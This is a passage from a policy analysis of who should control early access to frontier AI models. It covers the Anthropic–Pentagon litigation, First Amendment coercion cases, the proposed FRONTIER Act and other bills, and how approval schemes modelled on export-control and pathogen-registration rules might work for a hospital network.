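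The appeals court and Judge Lin drew opposite conclusions from the Pentagon's continued dealings with Anthropic. The appeals court thought the dealings suggested that officials did not mind the company's public statements, while Judge Lin thought they suggested that officials did not really fear sabotage and wanted to punish the company publicly before making a deal.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. Anthropic argued that the ruling extends a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In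 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither law lets the Pentagon choose a developer's partners. But if the September ruling stands, the Pentagon could plausibly threaten to designate any developer that sells to it, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review warns that the ruling's reasoning could even cover a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay. A designation would do limited damage, because the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and a designated developer could still give its model to a hospital.

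### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and put those contracts ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. In 2023, President Biden used the act in an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

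Hegseth's threat in February went further, because he wanted to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on terms it had refused. He did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide whether the act allows this. Giving the government priority for an existing product is different from making a company change the product or drop its conditions of use.

The act is also poorly suited to choosing early-access partners. A priority order would get the government its own copy sooner but would not by itself keep anyone else from having one. The allocation power fits better. If a developer had too little computing capacity for all its customers, officials might claim the authority to direct some of it to power companies, leaving less for others. The developer could challenge such an order, which would be public or at least written down. A company would have more difficulty contesting an informal request,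 which is also easier for officials to make.

### When a request becomes a threat

The US Supreme Court has long held that officials may not use threats to get around limits on their own power. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles that it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer would visit one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists, and the distributor stopped selling the books.

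Rhode Island argued that the distributor had been free to ignore the commission's notices. The Court rejected this because people do not lightly disregard officials who hint at prosecution. It held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, even though nobody had formally ordered the distributor to do anything.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to commercial relationships. The NRA claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's for unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would violate the First Amendment if the NRA could prove it. An official may criticise an organisation and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten those others with enforcement to suppress the organisation's speech.

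Courts consider how the official worded the request, whether he had power over the recipient, whether he mentioned consequences, and whether the recipient took the request as a threat. The evidence about GPT-5.6 is mixed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick clearly had power over OpenAI, and Altman's memo to staff suggests he took the government's answer as final, but nobody has reported any threat of a penalty.

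In late April, when Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, officials objected to its adding 70 more Mythos partners. A judge could consider that conflict when deciding how the company would have understood the objection. But a poor relationship is not itself a threat, so Anthropic would still need evidence that officials meant to punish it if it added the partners.

### What a developer would have to prove

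The cases on coercion protect speech, which makes them hard to apply to a partner list. When officials asked Anthropic not to add partners, they apparently wanted fewer people to have a powerful hacking tool, and they were not reported to be trying to silence anyone. To rely on these cases, a developer would have to show either that sharing a model is a form of speech or that officials targeted the company because of something it had said.

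The second argument worked for Anthropic in California. A company making it has to prove three things:

- It engaged in speech that the First Amendment protects.
- The government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak.
- The speech was a substantial reason for that response.

The government can still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Suppose OpenAI criticises customer approvals, as it did in June, and an agency cancels its contract a week later. OpenAI would have a good claim if an official had written that the company needed to be taught a lesson. If OpenAI instead said nothing in public but gave the model to a bank over officials' objections, its case would be harder, because the government could say that it cancelled the contract over the company's conduct. OpenAI could still point to Judge Lin's ruling that Anthropic's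 private explanations to the Pentagon were also protected speech.

A developer could also argue that officials had exceeded their legal powers, as Anthropic did successfully against Hegseth's boycott. To bring that claim, a developer generally needs a final decision with legal consequences, such as Hegseth's public directive that every military contractor cut ties with Anthropic. If a developer drops a name from its early-access list after a call from a worried official, there is no order for a court to overturn.

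Lawsuits are also slow compared with model releases. Anthropic sued on 9 March and got a preliminary injunction in California on 26 March. Seventeen days is fast for a court, but the GPT-5.6 preview lasted only 13. If OpenAI had sued on the day the preview started, it might have released the model to everyone before a judge ruled.

### Why an excluded partner would find it harder to sue

A security company that suspects officials of keeping it off a partner list must prove more with less evidence. It must first find out whether officials ever saw its name. It also cannot sue for breach of the executive order, because the order creates no enforceable rights and sets no criteria for partners that officials could have violated.

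It is also difficult to show that the government caused the exclusion. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs who claimed officials had pressured social media companies into removing their posts lacked standing to sue. They could not adequately connect the pressure to the removals, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content. A developer likewise has many reasons to exclude a customer, such as the customer's weak security or its own lack of computing capacity.

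In *Bantam Books*, the Court let publishers sue even though the commission had sent its notices to distributors, because the notices named the publishers' books and were meant to stop their sale. An excluded company could make a similar argument if it obtained a message asking a developer to remove the company's name, but the government is withholding its messages to developers.

A claim of unfair procedure would face another obstacle, because a company quietly left off a list suffers no public disgrace and has no general legal right to buy an unreleased model from OpenAI. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on such a claim because the government had publicly labelled it a security risk and taken away its right to compete for federal work. A company rejected for criticising the president would have a better case, since the First Amendment would apply, but it would need evidence of that motive.

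### The free-speech objection and the security reply

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) objects to government control over access even without an open threat. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, FIRE's legislative counsel, John Coleman, called AI an "extraordinarily powerful expressive technology" and warned that a few people would control it without democratic accountability, according to Combs. In March, FIRE had joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others in a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

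If people use a model to write, research and argue, officials who decide who gets it also influence who can use it to express themselves. This argument is serious for GPT-5.6, a general-purpose model that ordinary customers wanted to use, but weaker for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had already restricted its partners to defensive security work. Neither ruling in the Anthropic cases settled whether a developer's choice of customers is protected speech. Judge Lin based her decision on retaliation and did not rule on the company's claim of viewpoint discrimination.

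The national security counterargument is that the government must be able to act on risks it cannot fully explain. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) criticises Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. In an early-access decision, officials might know from secret intelligence that a hostile state has infiltrated a proposed partner. If courts treated every urgent warning as coercion, officials might hesitate to tell the developer.

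But if an official warns Anthropic that a partner is compromised, the company has good reason to listen even without the threat of a penalty. Thayer himself accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He is concerned about the military's dependence on a supplier, which gives little support to a government veto over that supplier's other customers. Judge Lin also accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but she objected that the government had no concrete reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its models.

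### The evidence that companies cooperate freely

Anthropic's conduct is good evidence that developers do not cooperate only out of fear. While it was suing the government, it restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative, briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving the model to outsiders, and later gave government partners access. Restricting the model served the security aim Anthropic had stated publicly, though the company may also have been trying to win back official favour.

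Other developers seem to share that aim. Sources at leading AI companies told Axios in May that they wanted to work with the government to get defensive tools to security teams faster. Developers also gain predictability from an agreed procedure. Altman has spoken well of government testing, provided it is fair and quick.

Axios' May report gives another motive, the need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". A company can want to help defenders and also fear the consequences of refusing. Which motive is stronger may depend on what officials ask for. OpenAI's participation in testing is better evidence of voluntary cooperation than its acceptance of a restricted partner list, which it openly disliked.

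Most of the reported refusals involve Anthropic. It rejected the Pentagon's contract terms, and it reportedly refused to pause the release of Fable 5, which the Commerce Department later restricted. The second case is less certain because accounts differ on whether the government had approved the release.

Neither of Anthropic's refusals concerned who should get early access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is reported to have given a model to a partner over officials' objections, so nobody knows how the government would respond if one did. Anthropic's experience would still worry another developer's lawyers. In its request for a rehearing, the company argued that the September ruling leaves American businesses open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

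Anthropic has survived its refusal so far. National Law Review notes that Anthropic's valuation reportedly rose above $900 billion after the Pentagon excluded it, and other parts of the government still wanted Mythos. The company had a product that many customers needed, enough money to fight in two courts, and an early injunction that limited the damage. A smaller developer that depended on one defence contract might run out of money before a court ruled in its favour.

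## Whether a formal approval process should replace voluntary selection

Developers could choose early-access partners alone, continue choosing them with the government without a statutory basis, or choose them under published eligibility criteria. Congress could instead create an authority to approve each model's release, or each organisation that receives it early.

The power to decide whether a developer may release a model at all is separate from the power to decide whether a particular hospital or bank may have it before everyone else. Nearly all proposals in Congress concern releases. Some people who object to the secrecy of the current arrangement do not want the government to have either power.

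### Developers choose alone

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute come closest to this position. Sacks reportedly feared that even voluntary reviews would slow companies down, and according to Lennett, he dismissed the May draft of the executive order as "just something doomers wanted". Thierer called the signed order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and warned that officials could use such an open-ended order to control content and other matters beyond security.

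The argument for voluntary selection is strongest when time is short. A developer can give a partner access as soon as the two sign a contract, and can end that access the same day it decides to. If a developer wrongly turns down a hospital, the hospital can try a rival, whereas a government refusal could bar it from early access at every American developer.

Having rival developers helps less if they all prefer large customers, and criticizing government control does not solve that problem. Sacks may also accept more government involvement than this option allows, since one source credited him with the order's voluntary framework.

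### Government and developer choose together

The Trump administration chose this option in Executive Order 14409. Axios, citing the New York Times, reported in early May that some officials wanted the government to get new models first but not to block their release. The order follows that idea and adds joint selection of partners.

The best argument for voluntary selection is that officials may know which companies a foreign intelligence service has broken into, and they cannot put that in a published rule. Officials and companies can also revise a voluntary framework within weeks, while Congress might spend years on a statute for models that are obsolete by the time it passes. Even OpenAI, which disliked the limits on GPT-5.6, wanted to work with the administration on a repeatable process.

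Critics attack the arrangement from opposite sides. Thierer writes of the "continuing fiction of ‘voluntarism’", while Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Both could be right, because a developer may be afraid to ignore the government's objection to a customer even though the order does not require the developer to submit a dangerous model for testing.

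### Developers choose under published criteria

Under this option, the developer still decides who gets early access, but it has to apply a public test and tell rejected applicants which part they failed. The most specific version so far is Mingyan Liu's proposal that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit that organised September's coalition letter, makes the strongest case for publication. It called the White House framework the rulebook for protecting the public and wrote, "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work." Nolan reports that the group also wants enforceable federal rules for advanced AI. Publishing the rules would not determine who should apply them, so the group could support either this option or a statute.

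A hospital could learn from public criteria what it needs to improve, and the criteria would make it harder for a developer to favour its best customers or for an official to punish a critic. But a developer could publish good criteria and ignore them. An outside auditor could check a sample of refusals. If a developer had publicly promised to follow the criteria, the Federal Trade Commission might also treat a breach as a deceptive practice.

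### A statutory authority and the "FDA for AI"

Supporters of a statute argue that neither a company's sales team nor an official acting without clear legal authority should control access to models this dangerous. A law can specify who decides, on what grounds and by when, and let courts correct mistakes. Representative Lori Trahan says AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

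The administration considered a version of formal approval before the executive order. According to Axios, the White House was weighing an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new AI models before they reached the market. A working group of executives and officials would have designed the process. Some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI".

The Food and Drug Administration requires a company to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. An AI equivalent would make it illegal to release a model until the developer had proved its case to a regulator.

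The FDA mainly approves products and leaves doctors to choose the patients. However, it lets only certified pharmacies or clinics dispense some medicines. It can also allow a seriously ill patient to receive an unapproved drug if the manufacturer agrees. An "FDA for AI" could therefore approve models, recipients or both.

The comparison with drug approval has limits. A company tests a medicine against a particular disease, and the approved pill stays the same, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses and its developer may change its safeguards every few weeks. A regulator would have to decide which changes needed a new approval.

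### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that neither chamber has passed. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, including Trahan.

The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license private organisations to check developers. The official would not license models or their users. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these organisations, which would report on the developer's safety practices at least every six months. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that this approach covers the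 handful of companies with the most powerful models and spares startups.

The bill covers early access because a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer would be deploying a model if it gave a bank access to search the bank's own code, but not if it gave UK AISI access for testing. The developer would have to publish a safety report by the time the bank got access. If the deployment was confidential for security reasons, the developer could send the report to the under secretary and publish it later.

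The report would cover the model's intended use, general restrictions and risk assessments, but the developer would not have to name the bank. The government would therefore know that early access had begun, but not who had it. It already learns more from the customer lists that developers send to the White House.

The bill gives the commerce secretary a much stronger power in an emergency. He could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Roughly, this means the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The restriction could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so he could bar one company from receiving a model. The wording would probably also let him bar everyone outside a list, as Lutnick did in practice when he partly lifted the June restrictions on Mythos 5.

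An emergency order would go through these steps:

- The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. He must first let the developer respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
- The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons. He can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts.
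- The developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, DC. Before that point a court can hear only constitutional claims.

These limits are clearer than anything in the current arrangement, but they would not help much in a short dispute. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day could wait 30 days for a decision, and the provisional order could run for another week. The total of 37 days is about twice the length of the export-control order on Anthropic and almost three times the length of the GPT-5.6 preview.

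The bill also limits informal pressure. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the emergency power as the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that bypassed that power. But an official who gave another reason, such as a shortage of computing capacity, could still object to a customer. The bill might also allow the export-control order, because Lutnick based it on the risk of foreign military-intelligence use.

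An excluded company would gain little, because only the developer could request a hearing or apply to have the order withdrawn. A hospital named in an order, for example, would depend on the developer to argue its case.

### The bill's prospects

In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The sponsors then began to rewrite it, and on 19 November Trahan outlined changes that would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*). These changes address a criticism from Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill but wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent.

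Trahan's changes would also let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal bill does. By 29 November she had not released the full revised text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session starts on 3 January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Democrats will then control the House by 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. In September Trump said existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which suggested he would not sign new AI rules, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story republished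 by Ya Libnan.

### Other bills in Congress

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Sources told Reuters that the negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let developers challenge a decision in court, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could also send government auditors to test a company's products. None of the reported terms covers who gets early access.

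An October bill would give the government less power to act alone. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a dangerous model, according to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian-language account of Reuters reporting. The threshold is again more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals the company had made earlier in the year.

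Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to make testing compulsory. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department would test the most powerful models before developers could put them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September.

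Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go further and require AI companies to hold federal charters, renewed every 10 years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval. Government facilities would test high-risk systems before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act would only require developers to be able to shut systems down, for example by cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

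A comparison of these positions separates opposition to secrecy from support for licensing.

| | Objects to secret rules | Power over a model's release | Official approval of each recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Not his stated complaint | Opposes mandatory review | Not proposed |
| Thierer | Yes | Opposes licensing | Not proposed |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes | Wants enforceable rules | Not proposed |
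| Trahan | Yes | Supports emergency orders | Not proposed, though an order could bar a recipient |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Not the subject of their bill | Support compulsory testing | Not proposed |
| Jayapal | Not the subject of her bill | Supports charters and testing | Not proposed |

War on the Rocks published an argument that the administration should decide who gets full-strength cyber tools. But none of these bills, as sponsors or reporters have described them, would create a permanent authority to approve early-access partners. Passing one of them could leave the current way of choosing partners mostly unchanged.

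### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The steps are controls inside each company, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the results. A law based on them would regulate how a company manages its models but would not by itself decide who gets early access.

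Critics doubt that the companies can police themselves. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told reporters that reducing the risks would require legal liability and regulation. Business Standard points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out. CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have a board committee review its compliance by then. The White House statement, as CNA summarises it, adds nothing about partner selection.

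The companies could still use the accord to set common criteria for choosing partners. They have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they could write the criteria at those meetings. Their auditors could then check whether a company had followed the criteria.

### Two schemes that approve recipients

American law already has ways to approve organisations that want sensitive goods or dangerous materials. Validated end-user status, which the Commerce Department created in 2007, lets approved foreign companies receive certain controlled American goods without a separate export licence for each shipment. The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to register before holding listed pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax.

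| | Validated end-user status | Pathogen registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments | The health or agriculture department, after the FBI screens the people who need access |
| Main criteria | Civilian use, a record of obeying export rules, and willingness to accept inspections | A responsible official, plans for security, safety and emergencies, and suitable staff and facilities |
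| Time limit for a decision | 30 days after members receive a complete application, excluding time spent waiting for more information | No fixed limit |
| Review after approval | Record-keeping and possible site visits | Inspections, and renewal at least every three years |
| Appeal | No dedicated appeal for a rejected applicant | Written appeal within 30 days, then court |
| Names of approved organisations | Public | Confidential |

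Commerce publishes its list so that suppliers know where they can ship. The health and agriculture departments keep the names of registered laboratories confidential because a public list would help a thief, but they publish the rules a laboratory must meet. Their pathogen scheme shows that public criteria can work with a confidential list, which is what many critics of the White House framework want.

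When officials review a refusal, the law also lets them consider some information without showing it to the applicant, if disclosure could harm national security or an investigation. The applicant cannot answer evidence it has not seen, but it can still go to court. An authority over AI partners could handle intelligence the same way when it suspected that a company had links to a hostile state.

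Validated end-user status gives recipients less protection. Approval needs a unanimous vote, but a majority can remove a company. A removed company can't use Commerce's general appeals procedure, because the list of approved companies is part of the regulations and the procedure excludes changes to regulations. Export-control law also rules out most ordinary court challenges. In 2025 Commerce removed Chinese factories owned by Samsung and SK Hynix from the list with 120 days' notice, describing the change as closing a loophole. Under similar rules, an AI partner could lose its place because of a policy change, even if it had done nothing wrong.

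Validated end-user status is a poor comparison for AI models because it relaxes an existing licensing requirement, whereas no general American law forbids Anthropic to give a model to an American hospital. Congress would have to create a restriction before an authority could grant exceptions. A 30-day wait for a decision also matters little for the goods the status covers, which stay useful for years, but a model's lead over its rivals may last only a few months.

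Pathogens are easier to list than models, because restricting a model achieves less once a competitor publishes one that is nearly as good, whereas anthrax is just as dangerous when another laboratory has it. A registered laboratory also holds the pathogen itself, while the user of an AI model usually reaches it through the developer's servers, where the developer can record every request and cut off a user at once. The pathogen rules would better suit a company that wanted its own copy of the model's weights.

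Under the pathogen scheme, a hospital laboratory that finds a listed pathogen in a patient's sample does not need to register if it reports the finding and destroys or transfers the sample within seven days. An AI law could similarly exempt a hospital that lets an approved security company run the model and receives only the results.

### One hospital network under each option

Suppose a regional network of eight hospitals applies for a covered model on 1 March 2027. The network has six security specialists, a patient-record system from an outside supplier, and a scheduling program that its own staff wrote. As in the earlier worked timeline, partners get the model on 31 March and the public gets it on 12 May.

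If the developer chooses alone, the network could have an answer in a few days. But if the developer invites only organisations with an account representative, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, the network will not be considered. The developer could reasonably decide that six specialists are too few to keep the access secure, or it could prefer a bank that spends more. The network would not know which reason led to its rejection.

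If the government takes part, Homeland Security might recommend the network, especially if it serves rural areas. Officials might also know that criminals are preparing to attack its supplier. This could move the network up the list or lead officials to ask for better security first. But if the network is not among the cleared partners, the developer and the government can each say the other made the decision.

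Published criteria would let the network start preparing earlier. It might learn in January that every partner needs two-step logins and a record of who used the model, install both, and include the evidence in its March application. A developer with little spare capacity could still put the network behind larger customers. To prevent that, the criteria would also have to include a way to rank qualified applicants, for example by how many patients an attack would affect.

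With a statutory authority, the network's early access would depend on how quickly the authority decided. If the authority had 30 days, as the validated end-user committee does, the network would get its answer on 31 March, just in time for the 42-day partner period. If the authority paused the clock for two weeks because a document was missing, it would decide on 14 April, and the network would lose a third of that period. If it then refused and an appeal took another 30 days, the network would win its appeal on 14 May, two days after the model's public release.

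| | Speed | Security | Fairness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Days for an existing customer | The developer's own checks | Existing customers have an advantage | The developer need not explain |
| Developer and government | Unknown | Adds official knowledge of threats | Depends on who proposes the network | Each can blame the other |
| Published criteria | Days or weeks, with time to prepare | A common minimum, if someone checks | Every applicant faces the same test | The network gets a reason it can dispute |
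| Statutory authority | 30 days or more | Inspections and legal penalties | The same test and an appeal | A named official answers to a court |

Congress could avoid much of the delay by letting the authority approve organisations before a model existed. An organisation that qualified in 2026 could use its approved status for any covered model until that status expired. The authority would need to check the organisation again after a serious breach or a change of owner, and it might require better security for a more dangerous model.

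Delay also matters less when the developer doesn't plan a public release. A 30-day appeal is nearly useless for a model that everyone will have in six weeks, but it could be very useful for one like Mythos Preview. A statute could therefore reserve its full procedure for models restricted indefinitely and use a faster check for short previews.

For this network, published criteria offer the best balance, provided someone checks that the developer follows them. But no option would let the network repair its patient-record system, because the supplier controls the code. Giving the supplier early access might protect the hospitals better. The network could then ask an approved security company to examine its scheduling program.

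### Where the sides disagree about the facts

Some of this dispute is about principle. Even a perfect record by developers might not change Trahan's mind, for example. But several disagreements are about facts that officials and companies could help establish.

- Do officials improve the list? Besides the number of names it refused, the government could report how many refusals rested on information the developer did not have. If there were almost none, the case for official approval would be weaker.

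- Do developers overlook important defenders? An auditor could compare accepted and rejected applicants by size, security and the number of people who rely on them. If small hospitals with good security often lost places to large customers, voluntary selection without common criteria would be harder to defend.

- How long would approval take? The 28 messages about cleared partners probably contain part of the answer. The time between receiving a name and clearing it would show whether officials already need days or weeks, although a statutory authority with hearings would be slower.

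- How much harm could one bad choice do? Supporters of strict approval fear a rare disaster that would outweigh many delayed repairs. Their opponents think similar tools will soon be available to attackers anyway. Tests that compare a restricted model with the best public one could show how much a leak would add to an attacker's abilities.

- Would the government apply a law evenly? Published decisions and appeals make favouritism easier to detect, but they do not remove the motive. Trahan and Thierer both distrust a process behind closed doors, and they disagree about whether a public agency would be an improvement. The rate at which an agency refused similar applicants, and how often courts reversed it, would provide evidence, but only after Congress had created the agency.
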